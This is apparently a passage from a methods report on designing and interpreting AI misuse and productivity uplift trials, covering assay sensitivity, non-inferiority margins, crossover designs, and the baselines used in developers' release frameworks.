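Interpreting a tie requires evidence that the trial had assay sensitivity. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), its edition of the ICH guideline, defines this as the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A trial that finds a real difference demonstrates this ability, but a tie does not.

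Many ordinary faults can produce a tie. In an AI trial, participants may never open their assistant, the control group may secretly use a better one, or the tasks may be too easy. Graders who know that everybody had AI may grade borderline work leniently, even if they don't know which assistant each person used. The FDA points out that researchers hoping for a tie have less incentive to prevent such faults than researchers hoping for a difference. Random grading errors are an exception because they widen the confidence interval, which makes it harder to show that two tools are similar.

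The most direct way to interpret a tie between a newer and an older assistant is to include a third group with no tool. If the older assistant clearly beats no tool in the same trial, the trial was able to detect useful help, and the tie suggests that both assistants are useful.

Without a third group, researchers have to rely on earlier trials in which the older assistant regularly beat no tool under similar conditions. The FDA contrasts infections, where effective drugs reliably outperform no treatment, with conditions such as depression, where drugs known to work often fail to beat a placebo. AI assistance currently looks more like the second case. Developers took longer with AI in METR's first trial, and programmers using the smaller CodeLlama model saved no time. If two assistants tie, it is therefore hard to tell from past results alone whether both helped or neither did.

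Assay sensitivity matters just as much when a misuse trial finds no gain from AI. The FDA says that trials meant to show that a drug does not cause a side effect should ordinarily include another drug that does. A misuse trial could likewise include a small group given help that ought to work, such as advice from an experienced laboratory scientist. If that group did no better than the group with only the internet, the trial was probably too short or too hard to detect a benefit from any kind of help.

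### Showing that two tools are about as good

Failing to find a difference does not show that there isn't one. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers check whether the confidence interval excludes a shortfall as large as the margin they fixed in advance. In an equivalence trial, they check whether it excludes a difference that large in either direction.

The company considering a cheaper model could set a margin of at most 12 points. It chooses 6, to keep at least half of the earlier model's smallest advantage over no tool. If both models have a true success rate of 62%, a trial with 80% power needs 7.85 × (0.2356 + 0.2356) ÷ 0.06², or about 1,030 people per group. A 12-point margin would need about 257.

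The table shows four possible results. Each difference is the cheaper model's success rate minus the earlier model's.

| People per group | Earlier model | Cheaper model | Difference (95% confidence interval) | Conclusion with a 6-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 62% | 0 points (−13.5 to 13.5) | Inconclusive |
| 1,030 | 62% | 61% | −1 point (−5.2 to 3.2) | Non-inferior, and also equivalent |
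| 1,030 | 62% | 58% | −4 points (−8.2 to 0.2) | Inconclusive |
| 5,000 | 62% | 59% | −3 points (−4.9 to −1.1) | Worse, but non-inferior |

The small trial found identical success rates, but it is weak evidence that the two models perform similarly, because the cheaper model could still be 13 percentage points worse. In the largest trial, the cheaper model was clearly worse, but the difference was smaller than the maximum the company had decided it could accept.

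Researchers must fix the margin before they see the data, because anyone who has seen an interval ending at −5.2 can pick a margin of 6 to claim non-inferiority. In Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's comparison of a chatbot with a search engine, the interval ran from about 0.4 fewer new arguments with the chatbot to 0.8 more. With a margin of 0.5, the chatbot would count as non-inferior to search but not equivalent to it. With a margin of 0.3, it would not even count as non-inferior. They had planned to look for a difference rather than rule one out, so neither margin can be applied fairly now.

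A non-inferiority result also depends on the older tool performing as it usually does. If only 45% of analysts had succeeded with the earlier model, compared with about 62% in previous trials, something about the people, the tasks or the model would have changed, and the old margin might no longer be justified.

### Dividing participants among several comparators

A trial with several control groups can answer several questions, and the groups need not be the same size. Suppose the company has 600 analysts and wants to compare the new model with the earlier one and include a no-tool group to establish assay sensitivity.

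| New model | Earlier model | No tool | Power, new against earlier | Power, new against no tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 40% | Over 99% |
| 270 | 270 | 60 | 50% | 99% |

Moving 140 people out of the no-tool group has almost no downside and makes the difficult comparison more precise. The FDA notes that a smaller placebo group can also make a trial more acceptable to participants, and the same is probably true of a smaller group without AI. But 50% power is still poor, and the company would need about 1,150 analysts to reach 80% with the same design.

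If researchers care equally about every comparison with the new model, the new-model group should be larger than each control group, because every comparison uses it. The most efficient ratio of its size to that of each control group is roughly the square root of the number of control groups, so with four control groups it should be twice as large as each of them. But if the shared group's members happen to be unusually able, the new model will look too good in every comparison.

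More comparisons also raise the chance of a false alarm. With five independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 23%. Comparisons that share a group are not independent, so the chance is somewhat lower. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With five tests, each would use a 1% threshold, and the search comparison would need 238 people per group instead of 160.

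Researchers can avoid much of this problem by naming one primary comparison. It should fit the trial's purpose, such as the new model against the earlier one for a company considering an upgrade, even though a benefit over no tool is easier to show. They can also test several comparisons in a fixed order, each at 5%, and stop at the first one that isn't significant. This keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%, but any later comparisons are only exploratory.

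Testing several outcomes raises similar problems, and the guidelines recommend a single primary outcome. Hong and colleagues named one but did not correct their tests of four individual tasks, because each task reflected a distinct laboratory skill. Omitting the correction is defensible for a claim about one of the skills, but not for the claim that AI helped with at least one of them, since four independent tests have a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive.

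A factorial trial crosses two treatments, so that people get AI, search, both or neither. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* explains that researchers usually calculate power for each treatment separately, averaging over the other. Suppose that 40% of analysts succeed with neither tool, 55% with search, 70% with the model and 74% with both. The model then adds 30 points for people without search and 19 points for people with it, an average of 24.5. About 30 people in each of the four groups would be enough to detect that average effect. But a company whose analysts all have search needs to detect the 19-point gain, which takes about 96 people in each of the two groups with search.

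### Crossover trials and what people carry over

Each person works under one condition in a parallel trial, and under both, in random order, in a crossover trial. A crossover trial compares each person's results under the two conditions, which removes the often large differences in ability between people. To detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, a parallel trial needs about 350 people in total, while a crossover trial needs about 88 if the correlation between a person's scores on two tasks is 0.5.

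The saving depends on the first condition not affecting results in the second. In a drug trial, researchers can wait for the first drug to leave the body, but participants can't unlearn what an assistant taught them. Suppose analysts' reports earn a grade of 4.0 without AI and 5.0 with it, but analysts who have already used AI earn 4.4 without it because they imitate its reports. Suppose also that everyone gains another 0.3 points on the second task from practice.

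| Order | Grade with AI | Grade without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 5.0 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| AI second | 5.3 | 4.0 | 1.3 |

The average difference is 0.8 points, although the true effect is 1.0. Randomizing the order cancels the effect of practice, which is the same in both orders, but not the effect of learning from AI, which carries over only when AI comes first. The trial could instead overestimate the effect if people who have relied on AI do worse when they lose it.

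Researchers could discard the second task and compare only the first, but a trial of 88 people would then have about 29% power. A safer compromise is to have everyone do one task without AI, then randomly assign them to groups for the next, as Noy and Zhang's trial did. Nobody has learned from the assistant when they do the first task, and adjusting for that task's score reduces the number of people required by about a quarter when the correlation between the two scores is 0.5.

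Crossover designs suit short tasks that have little in common, such as translating unrelated paragraphs, but not studies of learning or of skills that develop over weeks.

### The case for description over power

Romero-Severson and colleagues reject much of this approach for studies of laboratory skills. They ran a pilot with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had no laboratory experience. All ten could use the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Over three days, participants tried to insert a gene into bacteria to make them produce proinsulin, from which the body makes insulin. They could try twice, and an expert helped those who got stuck.

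Three people with AI and one without it finished on the first attempt. After both attempts, four people with AI and three without it had finished, and tests confirmed proinsulin for three people with AI and two without it. The finishing rate after both attempts was 20 percentage points higher with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 31 points lower to 60 points higher. If the true rates were 80% and 60%, a trial would need about 79 people per group to detect the difference.

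The researchers conclude that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcome is too hard to measure. They would rather record the number and type of mistakes at each segment, and give observations of how people use the AI as much weight as the scores. They also argue that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from such studies.

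In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with video and voice repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to disappear with o1, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down. These observations are useful because a success rate would not have shown either problem. The researchers suggest that limiting a model's instructions about specific equipment could be a safeguard.

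The argument against testing is weaker. Variation between people is the reason to randomize and to recruit more of them, and it affects small studies more than large ones. The researchers' rule of thumb for sample size is also hard to justify. They suggest an AI group of about 1 divided by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure, so 100 people if that probability is 1%. They connect this to detecting successful uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one such success, and without a comparison nobody could tell whether AI had caused it.

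Their advice on choosing tasks also carries a risk. They recommend a procedure that almost nobody in the control group can complete, and suggest adding obstacles such as time limits, incomplete materials or mislabeled samples. This would make uplift easier to detect, but researchers who choose obstacles because AI can overcome them will measure more uplift than an attacker would get.

A small descriptive study can show that something is possible, where people get stuck, and what a larger trial should measure. It can't establish the size of an effect, rule one out, or rank comparators. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that measuring the size of uplift would take more participants, and they propose a few large studies whose findings would inform cheaper automated tests. Hickey and colleagues note that small trials can also contribute to a pooled estimate if researchers report them fully and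 guard against bias. *STREAM (ChemBio)* says that reports of uplift experiments should state what the experiments do and don't have the power to detect.

Researchers can also collect detailed descriptions within a large randomized trial, and the guidelines recommend gathering chat logs, screen recordings and interviews alongside the main outcome. Active Site's records showed that people with AI submitted their first requests for cloning materials sooner than people without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones. This helps explain why they did not finish more work despite starting faster.

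## Choosing a baseline for a decision to release a model

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge how much easier the release would make it to cause serious harm. This depends on what attackers could use if the developer withheld the model, which might be web pages written by people, a search engine with AI summaries, a rival company's chatbot, or the developer's own previous model.

### Marginal risk

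Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a method for judging misuse around marginal risk. They wrote about open models, which people can download and run themselves, and asked how much risk these models add to what closed models or older technologies such as web search already make possible. An analyst who follows the method works through six steps:

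1. Name the threat and the likely attackers.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

An uplift trial mainly provides evidence for the fourth step. Suppose a chatbot helps people write much more convincing phishing emails. If spam filters catch these emails as often as they catch human-written ones, a large gain in the trial may mean little extra harm.

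Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. In their own preliminary analyses, they judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made them much easier for non-experts to produce. They based the low rating on the assumption that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers. The rating also dates from February 2024, so it should not be applied to current models, which are far better at finding flaws.

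Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not a complete guide to release decisions. It does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release or account for the downsides of holding a model back.

### Four baselines for one model

Suppose novices use a developer's new model to attempt a harmless task that resembles part of an attack, and 20.1% succeed. The table gives invented success rates for four baselines.

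| Baseline | Novices who succeed | Gain with the new model | Risk ratio | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web without AI | 10.0% | 10.1 points | 2.01 | Whether a model this capable needs strong safeguards |
| Web as it is, with AI summaries | 12.0% | 8.1 points | 1.68 | How to prepare for attackers who now rely on search |
| Best model already public | 18.0% | 2.1 points | 1.12 | Whether to withhold this particular model |
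| Developer's previous model | 17.5% | 2.6 points | 1.15 | Whether the last risk assessment still covers the new version |

The web without AI is a suitable baseline for a safety threshold because, unlike the web with AI, it stays roughly the same from one release to the next. The best public model is the right baseline for estimating what one company's release decision will change, provided that model stays available.

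Safeguards complicate the comparison with public models. To estimate the full danger of a model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses. If researchers compared that version with a rival's public chatbot, which does refuse some requests, the difference in results would reflect both the better model and the removal of its safeguards. For a release decision, they should test both models as attackers would find them, and let participants try to get around the safeguards of each.

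### The baselines in current frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a framework that sets out when a model is dangerous enough to need special protection. All three use a fixed baseline for at least some of their thresholds.

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help relative to "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at that level. For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline is what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024. This version is from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026.

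The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July uses a later baseline for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold for these weapons if it lets a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has "access only to the best AI models as of 2023". The threshold for known weapons covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, and it has no baseline date.

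Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) measures the added harm from misuse "relative to a baseline without generative AI". The best models of 2023 already gave people some help, so a new model would probably show a smaller gain over Anthropic's baseline than over Google's.

All three companies can also take current models into account later, when they decide whether a dangerous model has enough protection. OpenAI's internal safety group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. Google reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk.

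Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that its systems look less risky given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A risk report normally needs only two executives' approval, but the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it if this argument plays a major role in a decision. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to alert the public.

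A fixed baseline helps a company decide whether a model counts as dangerous. Using a current baseline can then lead the company to apply weaker safeguards to a dangerous model. Readers of a release decision need to know which baseline the company used at each stage.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety commitments that, according to the European Commission, concern only the few providers of the most advanced models. As the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarizes Measure 4.2, signatories base their decisions about development, release and use on whether they deem the systemic risks acceptable, but the measure names no comparator.

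The code does use comparators in its exemptions. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lets a company skip independent external evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a similar exemption from publishing summaries of safety documents.

### Astra and thresholds without a comparator

Some thresholds do not involve uplift. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention. Testing this does not require a control group, because the model does the work itself.

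OpenAI applied this threshold to Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company wrote that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, citing internal evaluations and expert assessments. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary. OpenAI confirmed the classification in September, in *Path to Astra*.

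A threshold of this kind prevents a developer from making a model look safer by choosing a stronger comparator. But the result doesn't show how much of the ability is new. Attackers have long had automated tools for finding software flaws, so it would help to run the best of those tools, and the best public models, on the same systems.

### How small gains accumulate

The "boiling frog" problem affects release decisions too, because a model only slightly better than the last one may seem to need no new precautions. Suppose each of five releases multiplies the success rate by 1.15, starting from 10% for people who have the web but no AI. The fourth and fifth releases are the previous model and the new model from the example above.

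| Condition | Novices who succeed | Ratio to the condition before | Ratio to the web without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web without AI | 10.0% | n/a | 1.00 |
| First release | 11.5% | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Second release | 13.2% | 1.15 | 1.32 |
| Third release | 15.2% | 1.15 | 1.52 |
| Fourth release | 17.5% | 1.15 | 1.75 |
| Fifth release | 20.1% | 1.15 | 2.01 |

If each of five successive releases raises the success rate by 15% over the previous model, no single release looks alarming, but together they roughly double the rate (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01). Another five releases at the same pace would bring it to about four times the starting rate.

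Trials of ordinary size would probably miss the individual steps. Detecting the first step, from 10% to 11.5%, with 80% power takes about 6,700 people per group. If the developer tests each condition against the one before with 200 people per group, each trial has an 8% to 10% chance of finding a significant difference, and the chance that none of the five does is about 63%. A single trial of the same size comparing the fifth release with the web without AI has about 82% power.

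A developer that has compared each release only with the previous one can still estimate the total gain by chaining the results, which means multiplying the ratios. Suppose five larger trials each give a ratio of 1.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.95 to 1.39. Each interval includes 1, so no single trial rules out the possibility of no gain. The combined ratio is 2.01, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3.1, which does rule it out, provided the usual conditions for chaining trials hold.

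Drug researchers face a similar problem, known as biocreep, in non-inferiority trials. A new drug may be slightly worse than the established one and still pass. If it then becomes the comparator for the next drug, the standard can fall again.

Suppose the company considering cheaper models, with its margin of 6 points, replaces its model five times, and each replacement is really 4 points worse than the one before. With large enough trials, every replacement could pass. The success rate would fall from 62% to 58%, 54%, 50%, 46% and finally 42%, barely above the 40% for people with no tool.

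The comparator becomes less effective over successive drug trials and more dangerous over successive AI releases. In both cases, the remedy is to keep comparing each new product with a fixed baseline.

When Google decides whether a new version needs another full assessment, it compares the version with the last one that had a full assessment, which may be several releases old. Google's framework gives no numerical cut-off, but suppose it required a new assessment whenever the success rate had risen by half. If the last fully assessed model had a success rate of 10%, the same as web search alone, the third release would need a new assessment because its success rate would be 1.52 times as high, although only 1.15 times that of the second release. The new assessment would again use the baseline without generative AI, so the earlier gains would still count.

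The European code's exemptions could let risk drift upward across successive models if a model excused as "similarly safe" then served as the reference for the next one. Requiring every reference model to pass its own full assessment would prevent this.

### When an equal model is already public

One argument for using current models as the baseline is that withholding a model adds little safety if attackers can get an equally good one elsewhere. Anthropic argues more broadly in its policy that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

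The harm from relaxing a company's safeguards depends on whether attackers seek out the company with the weakest ones. Suppose that five companies offer equally capable models and that 1,000 attackers want help. Four companies block 90% of the attackers who try their models, and the fifth blocks 50%. If every attacker goes to the fifth company, 500 get help whatever the other four do. If the attackers are spread evenly, 180 get help, and that number rises to 460 if the four stricter companies relax their safeguards and block 55%.

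OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if another company releases a highly dangerous model without comparable ones. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, remain more protective than the other company, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Blocking 55% would be more protective than the fifth company's safeguards, but with attackers spread evenly it would fail the condition about overall risk, which is therefore the more important of the two.

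The main objection to the argument is that every developer can use it. Suppose two companies have equally capable, unreleased models. Without AI, 10% of novices succeed, and 20% would succeed with either model. Each company predicts that the other will release its model and concludes that its own release will add nothing. Both then release their models, and the success rate rises from 10% to 20%.

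The argument is therefore much stronger when a company responds to a release that has already happened than when it predicts one. The word "unavoidably" in Anthropic's definition matters because a competitor's future release may be avoidable. It also matters whether the public model is open. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it, whereas the developer of a closed model can restrict access. Even a new model that is only as capable as the public one may add some risk, because a person who fails with one may succeed with the other.

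In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, worries that other companies will use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But GovAI also thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary by a writer at Anthropic, adds that earlier versions of the policy warned that the company might drop key commitments if its competitors did not make similar ones.

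### Why a ratio cannot settle the decision

A model that raises the success rate from 1% to 4% and one that raises it from 20% to 80% both produce a fourfold increase, but in 100 attempts the first adds 3 successes and the second adds 60. A rule that required action whenever the success rate more than tripled would treat the two models alike.

The first ratio would also be much less certain. With 100 people per group, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5 to 35, compared with 2.7 to 6.0 for the second.

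A rule based only on the difference has the opposite weakness. If a developer applied a 10-point cut-off to success rates, similar to the one Amazon uses for its plan scores, it would ignore the rise from 1% to 4%. That rise could matter more than the other if more people attempted the first kind of attack. For example, 10,000 people attempting the first kind would produce 300 additional successes, compared with 30 if 50 people attempted the second. The harm from each success also matters, and an uplift trial can't measure that harm or the number of attempts.

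### What developers should report together

A developer should report the success rate in every group, the gain over a fixed historical baseline, and the gain over the best current alternative. Suppose a trial has 200 people per group, of whom 40 succeed with the new model, 36 with the best public model and 20 with the web without AI. The report could say:

> With the new model, 20% of novices succeeded, compared with 18% with the best public model and 10% with web search without AI. The gain was 2 percentage points over the public model (95% confidence interval −5.7 to 9.7) and 10 points over search (3.1 to 16.9).

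If the developer published only the first comparison, it could truthfully write that the new model gave no significant uplift over existing AI. Readers would not learn that AI had doubled the success rate, and might not realize that the new model could have added almost 10 points by itself. If the developer published only the second comparison, readers might blame this release for a danger that mostly existed already.

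A strong current baseline makes a reassuring result more likely, because the new model's added effect may be too small for a trial to detect. Detecting a rise from 18% to 20%, for example, takes about 6,000 people per group. Developers will therefore often have to compare their model with public ones through automated tests, although test scores are a poor guide to what people achieve with a model. When they do run a trial with people, they should treat the upper end of the confidence interval as a risk they have not ruled out.

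The fixed baseline is also hard to reproduce. Nobody can recreate the internet of 2021, so a search arm with AI blocked only approximates OpenAI's baseline. A baseline of 2023 models requires models that are still available, and companies regularly retire closed ones, as Kapoor and colleagues note. Anthropic could keep its own 2023 models, but outside researchers would have to use open models from that year, which were weaker than the best closed ones.

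Success rates are only one part of an estimate of absolute risk, which also depends on how many people would try, what safeguards would stop them and how much harm they would do. An early critique, IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, pointed out that Anthropic sometimes defined risk in relative terms, for example by requiring the risk of misuse with AI to be roughly equal to the risk without it. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to analyze the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

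Developers should measure benefits against the same baselines as risks. If an equally good model is already public, a new release adds little risk and probably little benefit. A developer that compared the analysts' 30-point gain over no tool with a 2-point increase in risk over public models would be weighing the benefit of having any AI against the risk added by one more release.
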